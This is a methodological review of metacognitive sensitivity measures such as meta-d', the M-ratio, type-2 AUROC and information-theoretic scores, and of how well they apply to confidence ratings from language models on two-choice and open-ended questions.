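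Rahnev first tested whether the measures fall when confidence ratings are corrupted. In a small share of trials, he lowered confidence by one point where the answer was correct and raised it by one point where it was wrong. Average meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98 with 2 percent of trials altered, and to 0.72 with 6 percent. All 17 measures fell, as any valid measure should. In practice, the size of the fall matters relative to random variation between samples. Altering 2 percent of trials lowered the average measure by 0.35 standard deviations in samples of 50 trials and by 1.04 in samples of 400. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty was much noisier, with less than 60 percent of the others' average precision.

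Rahnev then compared easy trials with difficult ones, and compared confidence ratings shifted upwards with the same ratings shifted downwards. The table gives the average effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two means in standard deviations. An ideal measure would have zero in both columns.

| Measure | Easier task | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type-2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 |
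| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d' − d' | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| AUROC divided by its expected value | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large, so difficulty has a very large effect on AUROC and meta-d'. Division removes most of this effect but overcorrects slightly. Subtraction overcorrects more, and all five difference measures gave significantly lower scores on easier trials in all three datasets Rahnev used for this test. Meta-uncertainty has the best result in the first column, but this may be partly because it is noisy, since random variation makes any effect look smaller on this scale.

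Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, reached a similar conclusion from the data of 6,912 people in the same database. Because d' is the denominator of the M-ratio, a d' that is too high by chance makes the M-ratio too low, so noise alone produces a negative correlation between them. Guggenmos avoided this by calculating d' from one half of each person's trials and the efficiency measure from the other half. Even then, meta-d' − d' fell by 0.17 and the M-ratio by 0.08 for each extra unit of d'. By that estimate, a person with a d' of 3 would have an M-ratio 0.16 lower, on average, than a person with a d' of 1. That is tolerable when comparing M-ratios of 0.5 and 1, but it is more than the whole difference between 0.8 and 0.9.

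The hierarchical estimate that Fleming recommends for small samples had a slope of −0.19, more than twice that of the ordinary M-ratio. The slope disappeared for the logarithm of the M-ratio, although a weak negative correlation remained when Guggenmos pooled participants across studies. Some of the dependence could also be real, because a person who puts more effort into the answer might have less left for judging it. Researchers cannot use a statistical correction to distinguish such a trade-off from a fault in the measure.

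### Mixed difficulty and lucky guesses

Both authors warn against mixing easy and hard items, which can inflate the M-ratio. Rahnev therefore advises against reading every value above 1 as a gain in evidence, or every value below 1 as a loss. Suppose, for example, that half the items are impossible (d' = 0) and half are easy (d' = 4), and that the observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than 1.5 units from the criterion. Across all items, accuracy is 74 percent and d' is 1.28. The type-2 hit rate is 0.51 and the false-alarm rate is 0.13, which correspond to a meta-d' of 1.76. The M-ratio is then 1.38, and a researcher might conclude that the observer had gathered extra evidence after answering, even though confidence and decision use the same evidence. Question sets for language models usually mix difficulties, so this is a serious problem for any M-ratio calculated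 from them.

Guessing also links performance to sensitivity, as Vuorre and Metcalfe (2022) argue in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance in tasks that permit guessing*. One would expect this link even among students who know exactly which answers they know, report high confidence in those, and guess the rest with low confidence.

| Answers known out of 100 | Options per question | Lucky guesses | Type-2 AUROC |
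|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None (open question) | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 4 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 2 | 20 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.67 |

All four students know exactly which answers they know and which they are guessing. Their AUROCs differ because no one can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, and the fewer answers a student knows, the larger the share of their correct answers that are lucky guesses. Comparing AUROCs between a two-option test and a four-option test, or between a test and an open question, is therefore risky even for the same student or model.

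### Habits of confidence and response

The second column of Rahnev's table is harder to dismiss than the first, because uncorrected measures are expected to depend on difficulty, but Fleming and Lau describe AUROC as free of bias. Doubts about the M-ratio are older than the table. Rahnev reports that *The nature of metacognitive inefficiency in perceptual decision making* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2021) found that AUROC, meta-d' and the M-ratio all varied with the general level of confidence, and that only meta-noise seemed independent of it. *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias* (Xue and colleagues, 2021) improved the method of recoding a person's existing ratings so that they lean towards one end of the scale, and also found that meta-d' and the M-ratio depend on bias. In Rahnev's larger comparison, a lean towards high confidence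 raised both and lowered meta-noise.

On a coarse scale, AUROC also depends on how readily the observer reports high confidence. With only two levels of confidence, it equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates. For the ideal observer with a d' of 2, this is 0.73 when the confidence criterion is 1 but only 0.59 when the criterion is 2, because the observer then rarely reports high confidence. A model that gives nearly every answer the same rating would have a lower AUROC for the same reason.

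Only one dataset was suitable for testing the effect of response bias. In it, 10 people judged the tilt of a striped patch while the experimenters varied how often each direction occurred and how many points it earned. This shifted the type-1 criterion strongly, but Rahnev found no significant change in any of the 17 measures, and their correlations with the size of the bias were between −0.04 and 0.21. In theory, AUROC rises when the criterion becomes extreme, as in the film-review example. With 10 people and a two-point confidence scale, the experiment can't rule out such a rise, and Rahnev calls the result preliminary.

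### How many trials a stable estimate needs

A measure can be valid and still too noisy to use. Psychologists check this in two ways. Split-half reliability is the correlation, across people, between scores from the odd and the even trials. Test-retest reliability compares scores from different days. Rahnev obtained very different answers from the two:

| Trials | Split-half, average of 17 measures | Test-retest, M-ratio |
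|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The test-retest figures come from a single dataset of 70 people who each did the task on six days. Of the measures, the simple difference in mean confidence was the most reliable, at 0.75 with 400 trials. But uncorrected measures partly reflect d', which itself had a reliability of 0.84, so their higher reliability may have little to do with metacognition. Average confidence was far more stable, above 0.86 at every sample size. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* also found a reliability of 0.86 for average confidence, in 120 volunteers who played a 40-trial game 15 times over eight weeks. So a short test can measure how confident a person generally is, but not how well that person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

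The values in the split-half column look too high. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to predict how reliability grows as a test gets longer, gives about 0.60 at 100 trials when starting from 0.42 at 50, but the column shows 0.86. Guggenmos found much lower values for the M-ratio in the wider database: at most 0.6 below 400 trials, around 0.7 between 400 and 600, and 0.85 between 600 and 800. Rahnev attributes the difference to the variety of conditions in those studies, which may be right. Most experiments on language models also mix conditions, so Guggenmos's figures are the safer guide for them.

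The reliability of the M-ratio depends on accuracy as much as on the number of trials. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials, reliability was about 0.8 when 80 percent of answers were correct and about 0.4 when 60 percent were. At 60 percent, it took around 1,000 trials to reach a reliability of 0.6. Implausible values occur even with many trials. Among people with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5, 2.4 percent had a negative M-ratio and 4 percent had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials, 10 percent had one above 1.5. Average reliability was also higher in studies that asked for the answer and the confidence in a single response (0.83) than in studies that asked for confidence afterwards (0.51).

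Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions within the same people and at least 400 for comparing different people, with a d' above 1 and a single level of difficulty. Guggenmos also recommends at least 400 trials for the M-ratio, with about 80 percent of answers correct. Comparing two language models is like comparing two people, so 400 questions is a reasonable minimum, and detecting a small difference between models takes many more. With 400 answers instead of the hundred, the AUROC's standard error would fall only from 0.056 to 0.028.

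Rahnev concludes that the M-ratio remains a good default, because every measure had some fault and none clearly outperformed it across all the tests. He expects meta-noise or another model-based measure to replace it eventually, but meta-noise takes more computation and exists only as Matlab code. Until then, he suggests repeating an analysis with meta-noise or meta-uncertainty when differences in performance or confidence could explain the result. Each of these measures shifts in the opposite direction from the M-ratio when one of those two factors changes. His advice seems sensible for two-choice tasks like the ones he studied. All six datasets are perceptual, though, and Rahnev expects the findings to hold for memory or reasoning but did not test this.

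### Confidence as information

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that needs no evidence axis and no normal distributions. It starts from the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, expressed as entropy in bits. If a share p of the answers is correct, then

H(correctness) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half the answers are correct and zero when all or none are. Learning the confidence rating usually reduces the uncertainty. Dayan calculates the entropy separately for the answers at each confidence level and averages the results, weighted by how many answers each level contains. The reduction is the mutual information between confidence and correctness:

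information = H(correctness) − H(correctness | confidence)

For the hundred answers, the calculation goes as follows.

| Confidence | Share of answers | Share correct | Entropy | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.870 | 0.559 | 0.257 |
| Medium | 0.29 | 0.690 | 0.894 | 0.259 |
| Low | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.971 | 0.243 |
| Remaining uncertainty | | | | 0.759 |

With 70 percent correct, the initial entropy is 0.881 bits, so confidence provides 0.881 − 0.759 = 0.122 bits. Dividing by 0.881 gives a normalised metacognitive information of 0.14, which means the ratings remove 14 percent of the uncertainty about which answers are right. This percentage isn't comparable with the AUROC of 0.74. Even in Dayan's worked example, where a person was right on 855 of 998 trials, including 415 of the 420 with high confidence, the ratings provided only 0.094 of 0.593 bits, or 16 percent.

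Small samples inflate this measure. Even if confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the share correct in a sample of 100 would differ a little between the three confidence levels by chance, and any difference counts as information. Mutual information can't be negative, so these chance contributions don't average out to zero across samples. Dayan corrects for this by shuffling, which means pairing the same ratings and outcomes at random many times and calculating the information each time. The average over the shuffles estimates what chance contributes, and is subtracted from the observed value. For the hundred answers it is about 0.015 bits, which lowers the information to 0.108 bits and the normalised value to 12 percent. With ten well-used confidence levels instead of three, chance would contribute roughly 0.065 bits, more than half of the uncorrected result.

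Once corrected, the measure increases with finer ratings if the extra levels carry information. Merging the medium and low levels reduces it from 0.122 bits to 0.089. In Dayan's analysis of perceptual data from 20 people, information kept rising on average up to about ten levels. Meta-d' does not increase in this way, because for an observer who fits the theory, more levels only make the estimate more precise.

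Like AUROC, the measure doesn't depend on what the levels are called, but unlike AUROC, it doesn't depend on their order either. If the model in the example swapped "high" and "low", its AUROC would fall to 0.26, because the model would be most confident where it is most often wrong. The information would still be 0.122 bits. A researcher who knew about the swap could use the ratings as well as before, but a user who didn't know would check the answers most likely to be right. It's therefore worth reporting the information together with AUROC or a table of accuracy by confidence level.

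Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, tested this family of measures on a task in which people decide whether two photographs show the same face and then rate their confidence. One of the measures, meta-J, compares the distribution of confidence for correct answers with the distribution for errors. It is 1.21 bits for the hundred answers, and becomes infinite if any confidence level contains only correct answers or only errors. Fitousi reports that the measures converged and takes this as evidence that they capture metacognitive efficiency. This is fairly weak support, because all the measures are calculated from the same ratings and outcomes and would probably agree even if they shared a fault.

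They do share one. Dividing by the entropy of correctness sets the ceiling at perfect knowledge of one's errors, whereas the M-ratio compares an observer with an ideal observer who has the same evidence. An ideal observer in a two-choice task stays far below the first ceiling, and how far depends on the difficulty:

| d' of the ideal observer | Accuracy | Entropy of correctness | Information | Normalised |
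|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.89 | 0.052 | 6% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.63 | 0.117 | 19% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.35 | 0.114 | 32% |

The confidence of all three makes full use of the evidence, yet the normalised score rises fivefold as the task gets easier. The score therefore measures sensitivity on a fixed scale, although Dayan and Fitousi call it "efficiency". It doesn't solve the problem that led to meta-d'.

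Dayan's second version keeps the benchmark by dividing the information by the amount an ideal observer with the same d' would provide. In the data from the 20 people, this version followed the M-ratio closely. Both measures become hard to interpret when the rating draws on much better evidence than the answer did. In one of Dayan's simulations, an observer with a d' of 1 received strong new evidence after answering. The M-ratio was 4.5, and the ratings provided 12 times as much information as the ideal observer's. The normalised score was 0.7, which at least shows how much uncertainty remained.

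The second version requires a d', so it works only where meta-d' does. The version divided by entropy requires only graded answers and their confidence ratings, so it can be used on open questions, but there is no ideal observer to compare with there. If the hundred answers came from a balanced two-choice task, 14 percent would be more than twice what an ideal observer with about the same accuracy could achieve, which would suggest either extra evidence or mixed difficulty. For open questions, we can't tell whether 14 percent is most of what the model could have known about its errors or only a small part.

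## Two-choice experiments that apply meta-d' to models

In a task with two possible answers, researchers can compare a model with an ideal observer that has the same d', which they can't do with open questions. Servajean and Servajean made this comparison for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508.

The models did three tasks. In the first, they judged whether a sentence, or part of one, expressed a positive or negative view, with human labels as the right answers. In the second, they judged whether a sentence came from speech or writing. For the third, the researchers took sentences containing the word "the", deleted one "the" from about half, and asked the models whether one was missing. Each sentence came in a new conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. The first task had 20,000 sentences and the others had 10,000 each.

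| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio (95% interval) | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.874 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 (0.66–0.73) | 0.805 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.852 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.726 |
| Spoken or written | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 (0.59–0.72) | 0.629 |
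| Spoken or written | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 (0.71–0.84) | 0.668 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.772 |
| Deleted "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 (0.62–0.79) | 0.565 |
| Deleted "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 (0.58–0.81) | 0.546 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1. Servajean and Servajean count a difference as practically important only if its whole 95 percent interval lies outside a band of about 5 percent on either side of equality, and all nine shortfalls meet this criterion.

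The shortfall on the sentiment task is less certain than the narrow intervals imply, because the labels came from people, who make mistakes. When the model is right and the label is wrong, the analysis records an error, often a confident one. Suppose an ideal observer is right 95.7 percent of the time but 1 percent of the labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy is then about 95 percent, close to that of the three models, and nearly a fifth of its recorded errors are correct answers. If it reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the criterion, its M-ratio is about 0.82, even though it uses all the evidence.

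Wrong labels can't explain the low values in the deleted-word task, because the researchers made the deletions themselves. Some missing words are obvious, while others leave a sentence that still reads well, and this mix of difficulty probably inflates the M-ratio. The true efficiency may therefore be even lower than the values in the table.

The sentiment task gives the cleanest comparison between models, since all three have almost the same d'. GPT-5 and Mistral have clearly higher M-ratios than DeepSeek there. On spoken and written sentences, DeepSeek is the best at the task itself but has the lowest M-ratio, 0.21 below GPT-5's. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d' is more than twice that of the others, but its lead in M-ratio is too uncertain to count as practically important. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, at its default medium setting, while DeepSeek ran without its reasoning mode,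 so the study can't show whether GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek comes from the model or the reasoning.

The M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks for GPT-5 or DeepSeek. Mistral's M-ratio on the sentiment task was 0.13 higher than on the task with spoken and written sentences and 0.20 higher than on the deleted-word task, so testing Mistral on a single task would have been misleading.

### When AUROC and the M-ratio disagree

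Within each task, the two measures put the models in nearly the same order. The one exception is on sentiment, where GPT-5 has the higher AUROC and Mistral the higher M-ratio, but that difference in M-ratio isn't significant. Comparisons across tasks are another matter:

| | AUROC | Meta-d' | d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, sentiment | 0.805 | 2.25 | 3.24 | 0.69 |
| Mistral, spoken or written | 0.668 | 1.77 | 2.30 | 0.77 |

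In this pair, DeepSeek's confidence seems much better by AUROC and somewhat worse by M-ratio. DeepSeek also has the higher meta-d', and the order reverses only when meta-d' is divided by d'. DeepSeek had more evidence because its task was easier. An unbiased ideal observer rating confidence on a continuous scale would have an AUROC of about 0.92 with DeepSeek's d' and 0.83 with Mistral's.

DeepSeek's ratings on sentiment are therefore more useful than Mistral's on spoken and written sentences for deciding which answers to check, but this doesn't mean that DeepSeek is better at judging its own answers. AUROC could support that claim only if the models had a similar d' and used the rating scale in similar ways.

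The reversal in this pair is uncertain, though, because the two M-ratios differ by only 0.08 and their intervals overlap slightly. In human data, Guggenmos found that the M-ratio falls by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d', and DeepSeek's d' is 0.95 higher. If language models show the same dependence, it could account for the whole difference. The contrast is clearer between DeepSeek on sentiment and GPT-5 on spoken and written sentences. GPT-5's AUROC is well below DeepSeek's (0.726 against 0.805), but its M-ratio is 0.17 higher, and the intervals don't overlap.

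### Ratings that use only one or two levels

On the deleted-word task, Mistral's AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, is compatible with its M-ratio of 0.69. Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence ratings there, and the models used the full scale only in the sentiment task.

We can illustrate the effect with an unbiased ideal observer whose d' is 0.86, the same as Mistral's meta-d' on this task. The observer has only two confidence ratings, and we vary how readily it gives the higher one.

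| Use of the higher rating | Correct answers that get it | Errors that get it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| For most answers | 89% | 80% | 0.55 |
| For about half | 53% | 33% | 0.60 |
| For few answers | 13% | 4% | 0.55 |
| Continuous scale instead | – | – | 0.64 |

Meta-d' is 0.86 in every row because the evidence behind the ratings is the same. AUROC is low in the first and third rows because between 73 and 84 percent of the pairs of a correct answer and an error are tied, with the same rating for both. The AUROC of 0.55 correctly reflects how little these ratings help someone who has nothing else to go on. The fitted meta-d' estimates how much evidence the ratings reflect, and a finer scale might make more of that evidence available to the user.

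That estimate can depend on a small number of answers. With a d' of 1.24, Mistral would make about 2,680 errors in 10,000 trials, and in the third row of the table, about 106 of those errors would get the higher rating. If only 80 did, meta-d' would be about 1.0 and the M-ratio would rise from 0.69 to about 0.8. If 134 did, meta-d' would be about 0.7 and the M-ratio would fall below 0.6. Mistral's actual interval on this task, 0.58 to 0.81, is the widest of the nine.

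More trials would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show whether the evidence is normally distributed. If it instead followed a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, the rates in the third row would give a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 0.69, and the same ratings would seem better than ideal. The first row would hardly change, at 0.72, because it depends less on the tails. With only two ratings in use, the fit has three free parameters for four independent proportions, so it can barely test the assumed shape. The M-ratios from the sentiment task are more trustworthy on this point because the models used all five levels there.

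The idea that models have something like an evidence axis has better support. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, treated the difference between a model's internal scores for the two answers as a possible measure of this evidence. They showed four models pairs of patches or shapes that differed in contrast, size or form, and varied how clearly the picture favoured one answer. In signal detection theory, clearer pictures should raise confidence in correct answers and lower it in errors, because an error on a clear picture happens only when noise pushes the evidence just past the criterion.

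Kumaran and colleagues found this pattern in every combination of model and task they analysed except one, where confidence in errors stayed flat. It also appeared when two of the models judged which of two cities had more people, although one of them was right only 62 percent of the time. On questions about more complex scenes, confidence in errors did not fall. These results support a single evidence axis for simple decisions, but they don't establish that the noise is normal or equal for both classes. They are also based on internal scores, and a model's stated rating from 1 to 5 may depend on something else.

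### Moving the criterion with a warning

In their second experiment, Servajean and Servajean gave the models the same three tasks without asking for confidence. Some prompts described one of the two answers as high-risk. A cautious model should require stronger evidence before giving that answer, so the criterion c should fall when S1 is the risky answer and rise when S2 is.

| Task | Model | c, S1 risky | c, no warning | c, S2 risky |
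|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Spoken or written | DeepSeek | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Spoken or written | Mistral | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| Deleted "the" | DeepSeek | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
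| Deleted "the" | Mistral | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 responded to every warning. Its criterion moved by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations between the two warnings, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 for the other models. Two warnings had no significant effect: the one against S2 for Mistral on spoken and written sentences, and the one against S1 for DeepSeek on the deleted-word task. DeepSeek kept favouring the answer that the prompt had called risky.

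With GPT-5's d' of 3.24 from the first experiment, a criterion of 0.25 means that the model labels 8.5 percent of S2 sentences as S1 and 3 percent of S1 sentences as S2. After the warning against S1, the first rate falls to about 1 percent and the second rises to 16 percent. GPT-5 makes more errors in total, but far fewer of the kind described as costly in the prompt.

This experiment measures how models regulate their decisions, which is a different ability from telling right answers from wrong ones in a confidence report. It includes no ratings, so it can't yield an AUROC or a meta-d'. The two abilities need not go together. Mistral has the highest M-ratio on sentiment, but its criterion moved only about a third as far as GPT-5's.

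Regulation still requires some use of uncertainty. If GPT-5 had avoided the risky answer by switching a random 13 percent of its S1 answers to S2, it would also have mislabelled 16 percent of S1 sentences, but costly errors would have fallen only from 8.5 to 7.4 percent, and d' would have fallen to about 2.4. Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in GPT-5's d' on this task, which suggests that the model switched mainly the answers with the weakest evidence.

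In other cases the warning did affect d'. GPT-5's d' on the deleted-word task differed by 41 percent between the prompt without a warning and the one that warned against S1. GPT-5 and DeepSeek showed smaller differences on spoken and written sentences. Dividing c by d' to account for these differences led to the same conclusions about the criterion.

Whether the models moved their criteria by the right amount is a separate matter. If the two classes are equally common and each kind of error has a known cost, the best criterion is

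c = ln(cost of a wrong S2 / cost of a wrong S1) / d'

By this formula, GPT-5's criteria on the sentiment task would suit someone for whom the risky error was about 8 times as bad as the other when S1 was risky, and about 20 times as bad when S2 was. A prompt that only labels an answer high-risk does not establish whether either ratio is appropriate. An experiment could test this by stating how much worse one error is than the other.

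### Other two-choice studies

In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a measure similar to meta-d' under another name. They turned questions from eight datasets into two-choice problems, collected a confidence rating for each answer, and compared this measure with the model's actual d'. Liu and colleagues consider the result closely analogous to the M-ratio. The result was far more stable than AUROC, with an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.01, compared with 0.29 to 0.73 for AUROC. More advanced models such as GPT-4 scored higher.

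Wang and colleagues fitted their model by least squares and required accuracy to rise with every step in confidence. An equal-variance normal model has this property whenever its d' is positive, so the main effect of the requirement is to rule out negative values, even when a negative value would be correct because the language model was more confident in its errors than in its correct answers.

This does seem to happen. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) asked six models whether they had produced a word themselves earlier in the conversation or received it from the user. When Llama 3.3 70B got feedback on each answer, its d' rose from 2.01 to 2.28, but its type-2 AUROC, pooled over both kinds of word, was only 0.34, well below chance. For words from the user, confidence tracked correctness better with feedback than without it, and Ranjan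 and colleagues attribute the low AUROC to a difference in confidence between the two kinds of word. Fitting meta-d' separately for each of the two possible answers might help clarify this, but they did not report such a fit. Each conversation in this condition had only ten test questions, far too few for a fit, although pooling the 200 conversations would give 2,000.

The one other study that fits meta-d' itself to a language model's two-choice answers is very small. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, wrote 45 short case descriptions and asked GPT-4.1-nano whether each patient's cognitive problems pointed to Alzheimer's disease or depression. Three versions of the prompt gave 108 trials with a definite right answer. The model had a d' of 3.46, an AUROC of 0.876 and a meta-d' of 1.07, giving an M-ratio of 0.31, less than half the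 lowest value Servajean and Servajean found.

Nazzal calls the M-ratio exploratory, and it rests on only seven errors. All seven were Alzheimer's cases that the model labelled as depression, and they came from at most five case descriptions. None of the model's Alzheimer's answers was wrong, so the fit had no confidence ratings from errors for that response. The observed AUROC of 0.876 is also hard to reconcile with the d' of 1.07, because an unbiased ideal observer with that d' would have an AUROC of only about 0.67, even on a continuous scale. When Nazzal ran the same test on GPT-5.5, the model made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined. Strong models need harder cases before AUROC or the M-ratio can be used to assess them.

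Other work comes close to this kind of experiment. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits signal detection models, including versions with unequal variance, to language models' answers and proposes meta-d' as a next step. In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025) calculated meta-d' for image classifiers and used it to choose which of two models to trust on the next picture. They recalculated it from the latest 100 pictures, which would typically include only one or two errors for some of their models, because those models were right more than 98 percent of the time. Their main test also had ten possible answers, and researchers disagree about whether meta-d' is meaningful for tasks with more than two choices.

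## Open-ended questions, where meta-d' is not defined

Most tests of language models ask free-form questions or offer four or more options, and researchers can't calculate d', the denominator of the M-ratio, from either format. The calculation requires two classes of item and a response that assigns each item to one of them, because the hit rate comes from one class and the false-alarm rate from the other. A model asked for the capital of Australia could write any name it knows. Its answer doesn't assign the question to one of two classes, so "Canberra" can't be counted as a hit or "Sydney" as a false alarm.

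*metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package for the 17 measures that Rahnev compared. For each trial, users must enter a stimulus coded 0 or 1, a response coded the same way and a whole-number confidence rating. In the worked example, a simulated ideal observer makes 800 two-choice decisions with four levels of confidence, and the package returns a d' of 1.93, a meta-d' of 1.84 and a type-2 AUROC of 0.76. Because we know the d', we can tell that 0.76 is about as high as this observer could get on the four-level confidence scale. With open-ended questions we have no d', so we can't compare an AUROC of 0.76 with a maximum in this way.

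Rahnev chose only datasets from two-choice tasks because most measures of metacognition don't apply to other tasks. Type-2 AUROC is one of the few that require only confidence and correctness, but it does not correct for task performance.

Questions with four options fall between two-choice and open-ended questions. The model's evidence is four numbers, one for each option, rather than a single number. The model might favor two options about equally or have almost no preference among all four, and its top choice is more likely to be right in the first case. Distance from a single criterion can't represent this difference, so the ideal observer behind meta-d' has no obvious counterpart for four-option questions.

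### Relabelling the answers

Researchers who want an M-ratio anyway can relabel the answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and treat these as the two categories. Servajean and Servajean say this is possible but warn that some of the assumptions behind meta-d' may no longer hold, and they note that other researchers avoid it. Where meta-d' doesn't apply, they advise caution in comparing any conditions that differ in type-1 performance or bias. They don't specify which assumptions would fail, which depends on where the relabelled d' comes from.

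It could come from accuracy, as if every question had been an unbiased choice between two classes:

d' = 2 × z(accuracy)

This gives a d' of 1.05 for an accuracy of 70 percent. But guessing is right 50 percent of the time in a two-choice task and almost never on an open question. A model that gets 30 percent of very hard open questions right is well above chance, yet the formula gives it a d' of −1.05. At exactly 50 percent accuracy, d' is zero and the M-ratio is undefined.

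Alternatively, correctness could take the place of the stimulus. Right answers then form one class, wrong answers form the other, and high confidence counts as the response "correct". Now d' measures how far apart the model's confidence in right answers and its confidence in wrong ones lie. So does meta-d', because both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. If confidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes, the results look like this:

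| Gap between right and wrong answers, in standard deviations | AUROC | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A signal barely better than chance and a very good one both get a perfect score of 1. Real data will give other values only because of sampling error or because the distributions have a different shape. The M-ratio is meant to compare confidence with the ability behind the answers, but this calculation doesn't measure that ability.

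### Three versions of one study

A 2026 study shows how much can go wrong with open-ended questions. It tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. In 224,000 trials, the models answered factual questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of Google search queries. The study used the normalised log-probability of the answer's tokens as the measure of confidence.

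The first version reported M-ratios. These are its main results for TriviaQA, with the share of answers that an automatic scorer marked as correct:

| Model | Scored correct | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3, base | 43% | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 54% | 1.39 | 1.36 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.05 |

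The author took Mistral's high d' and low M-ratio to mean that it was the most capable model and the least efficient at monitoring itself. But Gemma had the highest accuracy and the lowest d', so this d' evidently measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, not ability at answering questions. The M-ratios are close to 1, as expected when both quantities come from the same table.

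The first version also argued that M-ratio should be used to choose the model for a system that answers only when it is confident. If each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, Gemma's accuracy would rise from 60 to 77 percent and Mistral's from 43 to 71 percent. Abstaining added 17 points for Gemma and 28 for Mistral, so on these figures Mistral's confidence was more useful, as its higher AUROC would suggest. Gemma's final accuracy was still higher because it answered more of the full set of questions correctly.

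In the second version, the author dropped the M-ratio, reasoning that open questions involve no choice between two alternatives, and used normalised metacognitive information instead. This is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It ranked the four models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy, which suggested that the confidence of more accurate models is a poorer guide to whether their answers are right.

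The pattern was also fragile. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect inverse ranking arises by chance once in 24 times, and a perfect ranking in either direction once in 12. In the first version's figures, two of the models were practically tied at 43 percent, so scoring a few answers differently could have broken the pattern.

Scoring errors led the author to withdraw the inverse relation in the third version, in July 2026. The author checked the automatic scorer against 1,830 human judgments and found that it had missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers. Its errors depended on the length of the answer and affected some models more than others. With corrected labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. A correlation of −0.80 or lower occurs in 4 of the 24 possible orders, so the TriviaQA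 figure is very weak evidence of an inverse relation.

The author had preregistered the analyses and checked that the results held up under other choices. For example, using three or six confidence bins instead of four changed the M-ratios by at most 0.048. Neither step could reveal the fault, because every analysis relied on the same labels.

### How scoring errors create findings

The hundred answers from the first section show how an inaccurate scorer can produce a relation between accuracy and sensitivity. The model gave 70 right answers, 40 with high confidence, 20 with medium and 10 with low. Suppose the scorer marks 15 of these right answers as wrong.

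| Scoring | Apparent accuracy | AUROC | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 70% | 0.74 | 14% |
| Rejects 15 right answers at random | 55% | 0.66 | 7% |
| Rejects half of the right answers with medium or low confidence | 55% | 0.82 | 29% |

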